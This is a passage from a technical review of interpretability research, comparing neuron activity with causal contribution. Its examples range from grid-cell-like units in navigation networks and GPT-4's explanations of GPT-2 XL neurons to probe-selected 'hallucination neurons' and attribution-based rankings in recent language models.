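A unit with correlations of 0.8 at 60 and 120 degrees and −0.1 at the other three angles scores 0.9. The researchers counted units above 0.3 as grid units and units above 0.5 on a separate border score as border units. They called the rest heterogeneous.

The researchers chose the two types of network that best matched recordings from mice, UGRNN and LSTM, and set the activations of all the grid units or all the border units to zero. For comparison, they silenced an equal number of randomly chosen heterogeneous units, and repeated the random choice 100 times. Grid units made up 21 to 24 per cent of the layer and border units 16 to 20 per cent. Performance fell by at most 1 to 4 per cent, whichever group they silenced.

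When Nayebi and colleagues raised the thresholds so that only the most typical grid and border units counted, silencing these units did about as much harm as silencing heterogeneous units. At low thresholds, silencing grid units did slightly more harm than silencing heterogeneous units in the UGRNN and slightly less in the LSTM. So a clean grid or border pattern was not a reliable sign that a unit mattered more than a heterogeneous one.

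Unlike Luo and colleagues, they changed the network's own computation and did not retrain anything afterwards. But the small losses make the comparison less informative. If silencing nearly a quarter of a layer has so little effect, the remaining units must supply most of what the output needs, and differences between groups of that size would be hard to detect. The silenced layer also came after the recurrent part of the network, which keeps the running estimate of position. The experiment therefore shows which units the output depends on to report position, but not whether grid-like activity helps update that estimate as the agent moves.

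The heterogeneous units may have counterparts in the brain. Nayebi and colleagues predicted the activity of each mouse's cells from those of other mice at least as well for heterogeneous cells as for grid cells, so the irregular patterns are not just noise. Neuroscientists may also overestimate how common neatly tuned cells are. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, some researchers argue that single-electrode recordings can miss quieter neighbouring cells that respond to a range of stimuli, though the dispute remains unresolved.

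Results from Nayebi and colleagues also weaken the argument that grid-like tuning reveals a solution to path integration. They compared the distribution of grid scores in each network with that of 620 cells recorded in mice, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The results for one version of the UGRNN were as follows:

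| Training | Distance from the mouse grid scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0.122 |
| Path integration, with simulated place cells as the output | 0.039 |
| Path integration, with coordinates as the output | 0.518 |

Both networks learned to track position, but training made one more like the mouse cells and the other much less like them. In most of the other designs, the untrained network matched the mouse grid scores better than the trained ones. Brain-like grid tuning therefore depends heavily on the network's design and the form of its output, not just on the task.

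### How later processing changes a unit's contribution

Fakhar and colleagues cite similar mismatches in experiments on macaques, where brain regions that were not needed for a task still contained decodable information about it. To show how activity and causal contribution can differ, they built three simple examples from 30 sine waves, one for each combination of five amplitudes and six frequencies. Each wave represents the activity of one input to an artificial neuron. They removed the waves in many combinations and calculated each wave's Shapley value at every moment, which is its average contribution over all the groups it could join.

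When the neuron only added the waves, each wave's contribution equaled its activity. When the neuron doubled the sum, each contribution was twice the activity, so the two curves had the same shape but different heights. In the last example, the neuron passed the sum through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. This changed both the size and shape of the contributions.

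A case with two inputs shows why. In the table, the first input is 1 at both moments, while the second changes from 0 to 3.

| Second input | First input's contribution to the sum | To twice the sum | To tanh of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.38 |

When the second input is 0, the first contributes tanh(1), or 0.76. When the second input is 3, it alone brings the output to tanh(3), or 0.995, so adding the first raises the output by only 0.004. The Shapley value averages this increase with the 0.76 that the first input contributes alone, which gives 0.38. The first input's contribution has halved although its activity hasn't changed. Recording that input alone could not reveal this, because the drop comes from the second input and how the neuron transforms the sum.

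Fakhar and colleagues then studied the 36-unit network described earlier. It is an echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which only the output weights are trained. Each unit "echoes" the incoming signal with its own distortion. During training, the researchers fed the network a chaotic series of numbers through connections that lead from the output back to the units. They then disconnected the series, and the network had to continue it from its own output.

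They expected each unit's activity to differ from its contribution but still be a good guide to it. Instead, the correlation between the two over time was positive for some units, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. A researcher who looked only for strong activity would have dismissed the nearly silent unit mentioned earlier, despite its large contribution.

Output weights explain part of the difference. An activation of 0.007 adds 0.007 to the output if the unit's output weight is 1, but 0.7 if the weight is 100. Fakhar and colleagues compared three units. The activity of the unit with the largest output weight varied little, but its contributions varied widely, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite pattern. They found the same relationship when they repeated the analysis 50 times with different random starting points.

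But weights alone can't explain the correlations near zero. Multiplying a unit's activity by a fixed weight only stretches or flips the curve, so the correlation between activity and contribution would always be exactly 1 or −1. Fakhar and colleagues attribute the correlations near zero to interactions between units, since removing one unit changes the activity of the others. The new output weights they fitted after each removal may also contribute.

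Chaos might also exaggerate the contributions, because small changes to a chaotic series grow over time, and removing even a minor unit could change the continuation. Fakhar and colleagues therefore also examined a network that produces a sine wave at a requested frequency, a task in which the exact course of the output doesn't matter. In that network too, a unit's activity did not reliably indicate its contribution.

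## Do written explanations of language-model neurons survive intervention?

Researchers labeled spatial units by applying fixed criteria to recordings, but descriptions of language-model neurons are more often sentences written by another language model. GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were the largest such collection when they appeared in May 2023. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In September 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the explanations, first against what activates the neurons and then against what the neurons do to the output.

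### Do the neurons activate when they should?

Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations, chosen at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. They counted about 1,700 such explanations; OpenAI had announced "over 1,000".

The researchers treated each explanation as standing for a set of words and phrases. For "days of the week", GPT-3.5 would list 20 members of the set and write a sentence around each one. If the neuron stayed inactive on "Thursday", the explanation was wrong about that word. To find words that the explanation missed, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one belonged to the set. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

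Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons activated on about two thirds of the inputs that their explanations covered. Average recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered only half of the inputs that activated the neurons. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's explanations do contain real information about what activates the neurons.

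The mistakes often followed a pattern. The neuron described as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days it failed to activate on did not follow "on". The explanation listed the most common words in that position but left out the position itself. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on "drastic" and "enormous" as on "negligible" and "tiny". Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations that had missed some of a neuron's activating inputs, and in at least six the missed inputs included opposites of the described concept. Most of the missed inputs were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own, as expected if one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Explanations about the form of words, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62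 for the rest.

The recall test was somewhat strict because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from the passages that activated each neuron most. An explanation could describe a neuron's strong responses correctly and still have low recall because it missed many faint ones. Precision doesn't have this problem, because a neuron that stays at or below zero on "Thursday" would also fail the precision test at any higher threshold.

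### How a high score can hide false predictions

Across the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so a higher score didn't indicate a better explanation. But all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range. Explanations that score 0.9 could still be better than ones that score 0.1.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad explanation can score so well. The original score used ten passages for each neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, its precision would be 0.5. The five top passages all contain "2000", where the explanation is right. The mistake can lower the score only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If a proportion p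 of all passages do, the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the incorrect explanation would get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200, because the random passages would rarely include "2001". The chance of catching the error is probably a little higher than that implies, because texts that mention 2000 often mention 2001 as well, so the top passages might reveal it. Adding more random passages would help only slowly, since it would take nearly 700 to have an even chance of drawing one with "2001". Writing test sentences from the explanation solves the problem, because half of them would contain "2001".

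The problem is the choice of passages, not correlation itself, since correlation over a whole collection passed the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, as did F1.

Choosing neurons for their high scores adds a further bias. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) compared several prompts for explaining the same GPT-2 XL neurons. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the original prompt did best on neurons that had already scored highly with it, but this advantage disappeared on randomly chosen neurons. Some of the high scores therefore reflected how well that prompt happened to do on those neurons.

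### Swapping the neurons that an explanation picks out

Even a perfect account of what activates a neuron does not establish the neuron's effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. This neuron might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences. Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects with interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another.

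They pooled explanations that seemed to concern the same concept rather than testing each one separately. For example, "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity" both counted as "numbers". Six concepts covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27 per cent of the total, and each concept had two tasks.

| Concept | Share of all explanations | What the model had to do |
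|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; judge whether one year came before or after another |
| Verbs | 9% | Choose the right tense; continue a transitive or intransitive verb |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| People's names | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; name the office a person held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose the right tense; name the next day |
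| Plurals | 0.1% | Choose a verb that agrees with a noun; choose a pronoun that does |

For each task, the researchers collected at least 30 words that GPT-2 XL handled correctly in the prompt, then made 256 random pairs of prompts. In the capitals task, one prompt might ask about Canada and the other about France. If the neurons swapped between them encode the country and the model uses those neurons, the Canada prompt should produce "Paris". In the first 24 layers, the researchers swapped activations at the concept word, here the country's name. In later layers, they swapped them at the last word of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

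They ranked the neurons in three ways, using GPT-4's explanations and their scores, how well activations separated the concept's words from the other words in the test prompts, and random order. For each ranking, they swapped the activations of the top 1, 6, 12, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of neurons at the same time and measured the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the model gave the predicted answer.

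Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random on every task except numbers, where they did better. Neurons chosen by ranking activations did far better than both on every task. Huang and colleagues conclude that an engineer who used the explanations to decide which weights to edit would do about as well by choosing neurons at random.

Swapping more neurons raised interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect, and the 20 per cent of neurons in that layer with the highest correlations accounted for 80 per cent of that effect. In the middle and later layers, a strong effect required swapping several consecutive layers together.

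### What the explanations lost

The ranking that succeeded was also correlational. It used only activations, not the neurons' effects on the output, yet it found groups of neurons that changed the model's answers. The activations contained information about which neurons to choose, and much of it was missing from the written explanations. So the experiment is not evidence that correlations are useless for finding neurons that matter.

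Information about a neuron could have been lost at several steps. GPT-4 saw only the passages that activated the neuron most, and it summarized them in a short phrase. Huang and colleagues then reduced the phrase to a broad concept such as "verbs". The direct ranking avoided these steps by using each neuron's actual activations, including how well they separated the concept's words from others.

Huang and colleagues also calculated the direct ranking on the test prompts themselves, whereas GPT-4 had worked from passages in the model's training text. A neuron may separate countries from other words in "The capital of Canada is" but not elsewhere. Part of the gap may therefore come from matching the neurons to the prompts rather than from avoiding written explanations. Calculating the correlations on separate text, or letting GPT-4 write its explanations from the task prompts, would show how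 large that part is. The direct ranking was not circular, though, because it never used the model's answers.

### Why no single neuron changed the answer

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. They estimated that the relevant groups contain hundreds of neurons. For scale, a fifth of a GPT-2 XL layer is 1,280 neurons.

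Their first test had already suggested that information about a concept is spread across many neurons. They trained a simple classifier to recognise an explanation's concept from the activations of one or more neurons. With the one neuron whose explanation best matched the concept, the F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for one random neuron. With the 16 best-matching neurons, it was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons from a single layer. An explanation therefore helps to find a single neuron that encodes a concept, but 16 random neurons encode it almost as well as 16 chosen by their explanations.

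Several neurons can each represent part of the information about a number. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined first-layer neurons that strongly affect arithmetic in Llama 3-8B, a newer and larger model from Meta. One activates on numbers greater than 100, another on numbers near 17 or 170, and a third on numbers that end in 8. Suppose a researcher swaps the third neuron's activation from a prompt about 58 into a prompt about 51. That neuron now indicates a final 8, but every other neuron still has its value for 51, so the model would probably not answer as if the number were 58. The swap would fail even though "numbers that end in 8" is an accurate description and the model uses the neuron. A failed swap of one neuron is therefore weak evidence against its description. The pooling that Huang and colleagues used would also have given all three neurons the same label, "numbers".

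Small groups of neurons can still control a model's behaviour if researchers choose them by their effects. About 1 per cent of the neurons in that first layer of Llama 3-8B were enough to preserve most of its arithmetic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in a close relative, Llama 3.1 8B, using sentence openings such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". On 300 pairs of prompts, they estimated each neuron's effect from how much its activation differed between the singular and plural versions and how strongly a small change in it would shift the model's preference between the two verbs. They then tested the highest-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs.

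The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb when all but about 200 neurons were held at their average activations. It lost nearly all of that preference when only those 200 were held at their averages. (A neuron at two word positions counts as two.) On another task, where the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps and changed the answer by steering them.

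These results are some evidence against the suggestion by Huang and colleagues that neurons are the wrong unit to study. In a newer model, a few hundred of the 458,752 neurons were enough to control a grammatical choice much like the one in their plurals task. But Arora and colleagues found these neurons by estimating causal effects, so the result is not evidence that written explanations can find such neurons.

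### How far does the negative result reach?

Pooling makes the result uninformative for the rarer concepts. Only 0.1 per cent of explanations concerned plurals, or about six neurons per layer if they were spread evenly. The smallest group that Huang and colleagues swapped was 1 per cent of a layer, or 64 neurons. Most of those neurons would have had explanations that did not mention plurals, so the ranking could hardly have beaten random choice even if every plural explanation had been right. Time expressions, with about 19 neurons per layer, have the same problem.

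Numbers may have been the exception because they had the most explanations, roughly 830 per layer, and not because GPT-4 was better at explaining number neurons. But small group size can't explain the poor results for verbs and locations, which had several times as many explanations as the smallest group.

The tasks might also have failed to test what the neurons do. Both prompts in a pair contain the concept, so a swap only replaces one country with another. A neuron that is equally active on every country would transfer nothing, even if "countries" described it perfectly. This is a weak defence of the explanations, because the ranking by activations also favoured neurons that separate the concept's words from other words, and the groups it selected did transfer the right answer. A neuron could still serve some purpose that neither task involved, so a failed task is weaker evidence than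 a successful one.

Their audit also covers only one model, released in 2019, and one explainer. They warn that other architectures might have different neurons. Newer models may not be easier to explain, since OpenAI found that its method worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to describe.

### What does "related to" include?

Some of the errors are hard to attribute because it is unclear what the explanation predicted. One of GPT-4's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Suppose the neuron activates only on periods, and a researcher tests it on equal numbers of periods, question marks and exclamation marks. If "specifically" limits the claim to periods, the explanation has a precision of 1. If it only marks periods as the best example of sentence-ending punctuation, the precision is one third. Another explanation, "years, mostly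 from the 1980s and 2000s", leaves open whether the neuron should activate on 1995.

More than 30 per cent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", which can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues ask, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pizza ingredients, all Italian food or both. A reader of 300,000 stored explanations cannot ask what each one meant, as they could in a conversation. The ambiguity also makes the explanations harder to refute, because someone can usually find a reading that fits the result.

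*Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a more precise format, a structured language with separate elements for exact tokens, grammatical forms of a word and categories of meaning, each of which can be restricted to a certain context. This language could distinguish "days of the week" from "days of the week after 'on'". *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes much of the vagueness in neuron descriptions to the use of a single description for a neuron that responds to several distinct things. It splits a broad explanation into parts, groups the parts by meaning and revises each group's description according to how the neuron responds.

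Huang and colleagues also favour formal languages over ordinary prose. But precision alone only makes it easier to check the claim about which inputs activate a neuron. For example, "active on full stops and nothing else" is precise, but it doesn't distinguish OpenAI's capital-letter neuron from its sentence counter.

### Newer models and explainers

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the largest update of the original GPT-4 project, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a smaller OpenAI model fine-tuned for the task. The model wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron's most positive activations and 25 for its most negative, and the researchers kept the best-scoring description from each set. On 100 random neurons, the chosen descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who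 could revise each description after seeing its score. With a simulator that had no special training, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34 respectively. GPT-4's original explanations averaged 0.15, but the comparison is rough because the models, texts and simulators differed.

These descriptions are probably better than GPT-4's, but their scores can't show that they avoid the faults Huang and colleagues found. Choi and colleagues scored them on 20 top-activating passages and only five random ones, so the chance that a random passage exposes a false "2001" is the same as before. Keeping the best of 25 candidates may favour descriptions whose mistakes this test doesn't detect. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not represent a neuron's full behaviour, and that steering requires descriptions that also predict where a neuron is inactive. They found neurons labelled as biblical that were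 active on text unrelated to the Bible.

The work that produced the newer explanations did not repeat the interchange test, and it presents them as accounts of what neurons represent, not of how the model reaches its decisions. It is therefore still unknown whether these explanations would beat random choice in that test, though later studies have used steering to check descriptions against a model's output.

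The same gap appears in a newer kind of written explanation, which describes a model's whole internal state at some point instead of one neuron. Natural language autoencoders describe the state in words and pass the description to a second network, the reconstructor, which tries to recover the activations from the words alone. A good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the state, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that it can't show whether the description is right about what the state does. Several descriptions may allow equally good reconstructions while only one correctly predicts how the model will respond when a researcher alters the state.

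## Does ranking language-model neurons by correlation find the ones that matter?

GPT-4 starts with a neuron and writes a label for it. Many researchers instead start with a label, such as "past-tense verb" or "wrong answer", and search a language model for the neurons that best predict it. They record activations on labelled examples, score every neuron and name the few with the highest scores after the label. Often they also claim that these neurons produce the behaviour, although the scores come only from activations. The search can find neurons that matter. In interchange tests by Huang and colleagues, groups of neurons chosen by their activations changed GPT-2 XL's answers. But this result doesn't show how often high-scoring neurons matter.

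### Scoring neurons against a label

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's mean activation on examples with the label and on examples without it. Information gain is more general. The researcher sorts a neuron's activations into bins, from lowest to highest, and calculates how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label:

information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) × H(Y | b)

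Here Y is the label, P(b) is the share of examples in bin b, and H is entropy, which is 1 bit when the label is equally likely to be present or absent and 0 when it is certain. Suppose half the examples have the label and the examples are split equally between two bins. If 90 per cent of the examples in the upper bin and 10 per cent in the lower bin have the label, the remaining entropy in each bin is about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits.

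Both of these scores are calculated for one neuron at a time. A linear probe uses all the neurons together. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to predict the label. Researchers rank the neurons by the size of their weights. Because there may be more neurons than examples, they usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values and pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of neurons.

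The choice of penalty matters when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose neurons P and Q always have the same activation, and their weights must add up to 2 for the best prediction.

| Weight on P | Weight on Q | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three rows predict the label equally well and have the same L1 penalty, so if P and Q differ very slightly, which one stays on the list can depend on chance variation in the training examples. The L2 penalty is lowest when P and Q share the weight.

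If the model's output depends only on neuron P, a probe that keeps only neuron Q still predicts the label perfectly, even though Q, like unit B in the toy network, has no effect on the output. If either neuron is enough to produce the output, as in the OR circuit, ablating the one the probe kept also leaves the output unchanged, because the other still produces it. A short list of neurons can therefore predict a behaviour well whether it contains all, some or none of the neurons that cause it.

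### Parts of speech and the sentiment neuron

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a probe to predict properties such as a word's part of speech, and used it to rank neurons in translation models. The probe combined the two penalties, partly so that it would not pick just one neuron from a correlated group. Some of the neurons they found looked easy to name, including one whose top words were nearly all months and another that responded to "no", "not" and "nothing".

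Dalvi and colleagues first tested the ranking with the same probe that produced it. For English parts of speech, the probe was right 93.5 per cent of the time with all the neurons, 69.8 per cent with only the top tenth and 15.8 per cent with only the bottom tenth. Antverg and Belinkov later criticised the common practice of testing a ranking this way, because the result mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a new probe on the bottom tenth alone, it was right 80.6 per cent of the time, so those neurons contained far more information than the original test suggested. It is also unclear how much the neurons had to do with grammar, because giving each word its most common part of speech was right 91.6 per cent of the time. A probe that only recognised the word would therefore have done almost as well as the original.

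Dalvi and colleagues then set neurons to zero in an English–French translation model, starting with those that best predicted part of speech or meaning. They compared this with removing neurons according to a ranking that used no labels. For that ranking, they trained several models on the same task with different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. Removing the top 50 neurons in this ranking lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the BLEU scale, which measures similarity to human translations, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing the neurons that best predicted part of speech or meaning harmed translation more than removing those at the bottom of the ranking, but less than removing those at the top.

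This second ranking is also based on correlation, so correlation and ablation agreed strongly here. This is probably because neurons that several models develop independently tend to be useful for the task the models share. A neuron that predicts part of speech may not be useful for that task, since the model was trained to translate, not to label words.

A better-known case is the "sentiment neuron". In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported that one neuron in a language model trained on tens of millions of Amazon reviews strongly predicted whether a review was positive. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained sentiment classifiers on the model's activations, with and without this neuron. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 91.8 per cent with every neuron, 91.9 per cent without the sentiment neuron and 88.5 per cent with the sentiment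 neuron alone. On three other collections, leaving it out lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 random neurons each, and most of these beat the classifier that used only the sentiment neuron.

The neuron tracks sentiment, but so do many others. The experiment doesn't show whether the language model uses the neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest never silenced it while the model was predicting text. Instead, they retrained the classifier after each removal, as Luo and colleagues did with their location decoders. Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism of probe rankings is that they measure what neurons encode rather than what the model uses.

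### Hallucination neurons and their neighbours

In 2025, Gao and colleagues used a probe with an L1 penalty to identify "H-neurons", a small set said to detect and control hallucination, a model's tendency to state false or unsupported things. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 348,160 candidate neurons, and in its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They had the models answer each question ten times and kept only questions on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. The probe then used each neuron's contribution to its layer's output to predict whether an answer was right or wrong.

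The probe kept fewer than a dozen neurons each time, and they were often good predictors. In Gemma, the AUC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches, where 0.5 is chance. Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics. The first three test whether the selection is unique:

- whether each selected neuron has a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some neuron outside the set;
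- how much the selection changes when the researchers draw the training examples again at random and refit the probe, measured as the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number in either;
- how many of the selected neurons would also be at the top of a ranking with an L2 penalty.

| Questions for Gemma | Neurons selected | With a correlated partner | Average overlap after redrawing | Also top-ranked with L2 |
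|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close partner that the probe had left out. This count would be more informative alongside the same count for randomly chosen neurons, because almost any neuron may have a close partner among nearly 350,000 candidates. But the other two columns also suggest that the list isn't unique. If slightly different examples or a different penalty produce a different list, more than one set of neurons must predict hallucination.

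Another diagnostic compared the lists across datasets and models. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but the biomedical and web lists shared none. Yet the probe trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.87 on the biomedical questions. A probe can therefore work on new questions even when a new search on those questions would select mostly different neurons.

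In the remaining diagnostic, an intervention, the researchers multiplied the selected neurons' activations by zero or by two and compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Unchanged | Selected neurons silenced | Selected neurons doubled | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
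| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons selected by correlation have a modest causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Silencing the selected neurons caused a statistically significant drop in both models, but the test compared the silenced model with the unchanged one, not with the random-neuron control. On trivia, silencing the selected neurons lowered performance by 2.4 points, while silencing random neurons lowered it by 1.4.

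The direction of the effect also casts doubt on the name. If activity in these neurons caused hallucinations, silencing them should have made the answers more accurate, but accuracy fell whether the researchers silenced the neurons or doubled their activity. The probe kept neurons with both positive and negative weights, so the set may mix neurons that are more active on wrong answers with neurons more active on right ones. The researchers also counted refusals as wrong and did not check whether the intervention damaged the model's other abilities. These results are evidence that the neurons affect the answers slightly, but not that they produce hallucinations.

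Random neurons from the same layer are also the wrong comparison for testing whether the probe picked the right member of a correlated group. Cavus and colleagues propose that future work instead intervene on the closely correlated neurons that the probe left out. If silencing those neurons did as much damage as silencing the selected ones, the probe's choice would have been arbitrary.

### Ranking the same neurons twice

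In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared correlational and causal rankings of the same neurons. They gave the model a record with a website's name and its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, and asked it to copy one of the two. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word position to another. In this study, a "neuron" is one of the numbers in a head's output.

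The researchers first used ablation to find the heads that mattered for copying, and discarded heads that responded merely to network vocabulary. This left between one and nine heads in each of five models. Within those heads, they ranked the neurons by the average harm from setting each one to zero:

ablation effect = mean[log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, neuron set to 0)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the start of the correct answer. The other ranking orders neurons by information gain about whether the prompt was a request for network information or an arithmetic question with no record. To calculate this, each neuron's activation at the end of the prompt was sorted into eight bins. The table shows the top neuron on each ranking, identified by its layer, head and position in the head. The last two columns give the AUC of the neuron with the largest ablation effect as a detector of requests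 for network information.

| Model | Top by ablation | Top by information gain | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15, 1, 0 | 15, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29, 12, 82 | 29, 12, 27 | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23, 15, 8 | 19, 4, 1 | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32, 2, 141 | 32, 2, 7 | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 30, 0, 183 | 30, 0, 48 | 0.969 | 0.463 |

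The two rankings had the same top neuron in one model, Qwen3.5-4B, different top neurons in the same head in three models, and top neurons in different heads in one. The match in Qwen3.5-4B is unlikely to be luck, since the rankings covered all the neurons in nine heads. The shared head in Qwen3-8B isn't evidence that the rankings agree, because only one head was left to choose from. Ranking by correlation also had an advantage in all five models, because ablation had already narrowed the search to heads that mattered.

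Kadir and colleagues suggest that the rankings diverge because several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal. The label may also contribute, because a prompt with a record and an arithmetic question without one are so different that several neurons might separate them perfectly. Those neurons would then tie on information gain, and which one ranked first would be arbitrary. Comparing the full rankings, rather than only the top neuron of each, would show whether they disagree more widely. The researchers also ran the procedure only once per model.

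The neuron with the largest ablation effect was an excellent detector in four of the five models. But in Qwen3-8B it was no better than random neurons, which had an average AUC of 0.63 within the same head and 0.73 across all the candidate heads. A search for good predictors would have missed this neuron. The whole head had an AUC of 1.000, so its neurons seem to carry the signal together.

Agreement between the rankings did not make the neuron's label reliable either. The detectors were tested on new data, with 500 internet records from another source and 500 trivia questions. The detector built from the neuron the rankings agreed on in Qwen3.5-4B did little better than chance, whereas the detectors built from whole heads had AUCs of at least 0.97 in every model. The neuron mattered for copying on the original prompts, but its activation no longer reliably distinguished network prompts from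 others in the new data.

### Neurons that predict success

A neuron can also correlate with whether the model is about to succeed. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, had Llama 3.1 8B move an agent towards a goal on a five-by-five grid, described in one of six text formats. In all six formats, the activations of the same 286 units correlated with whether the next move was correct. These units also tended to be more active on unrelated questions about space, which fits the description "spatial reasoning". Silencing all 286 lowered the success rate only from 59 to 55 per cent. When a different set, which tracked the agent's position, was silenced, the success rate was 62 per cent.

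Martorell then removed every unit that correlated significantly with correct moves in the format used for the test. These made up 59.7 per cent of the units examined, and without them the model could not produce coherent moves. Statistical significance was therefore a poor way to select units, because requiring it in all six formats selected units the model did not need, while requiring it in only one selected too many to remove without making the moves incoherent.

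Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, on multiple-choice questions. They selected 300 features by how often each was active and how strongly it correlated with the gap between the ideal probability for an answer and the one the model gave. They removed the features one at a time and measured the change in calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Their measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence:

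calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model that is always 80 per cent confident but right 70 per cent of the time has a calibration error of 10 percentage points. Removing one feature changed this error by an average of 0.0125 points, and the middle half of the changes ranged from −0.0048 to 0.0283. Forcing up to 300 features at once, chosen by their ablation effects, did not help either. With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and the calibration error rose by 0.14.

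Miao and colleagues conclude that the model spreads information about correctness over many features. Their method uses a probe that reads the whole activation, and in one model it cut the calibration error from about 22 points to 6. The method adds the probe's prediction to the answer probabilities after the model has produced them, so its success shows that the activations encode information about which answer is right and that the model does not fully use it in its output. The ablation result also does not count specifically against choosing features by correlation, because each feature was one of at least 16,000, the researchers report no random features for comparison, and the features chosen by their causal effects failed as well.

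### Ranking by estimated effect

If high activity and good prediction are unreliable guides, researchers could instead rank neurons by their estimated effect. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates, called attribution scores, with simpler rankings in five language models. One of its attribution methods, integrated gradients, adds up how sensitive the output is to a component over a series of small steps. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards from the output through the layers, dividing up the credit for it.

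Here, "neuron" means one row of a weight matrix, which produces one number in a layer's output. The researchers ranked all the rows in a model and set the lowest 30 per cent to zero. If the ranking is right, the model should still predict text fairly well without them. They then did the same with the highest 30 per cent, which should ruin its predictions. They measured the damage as perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

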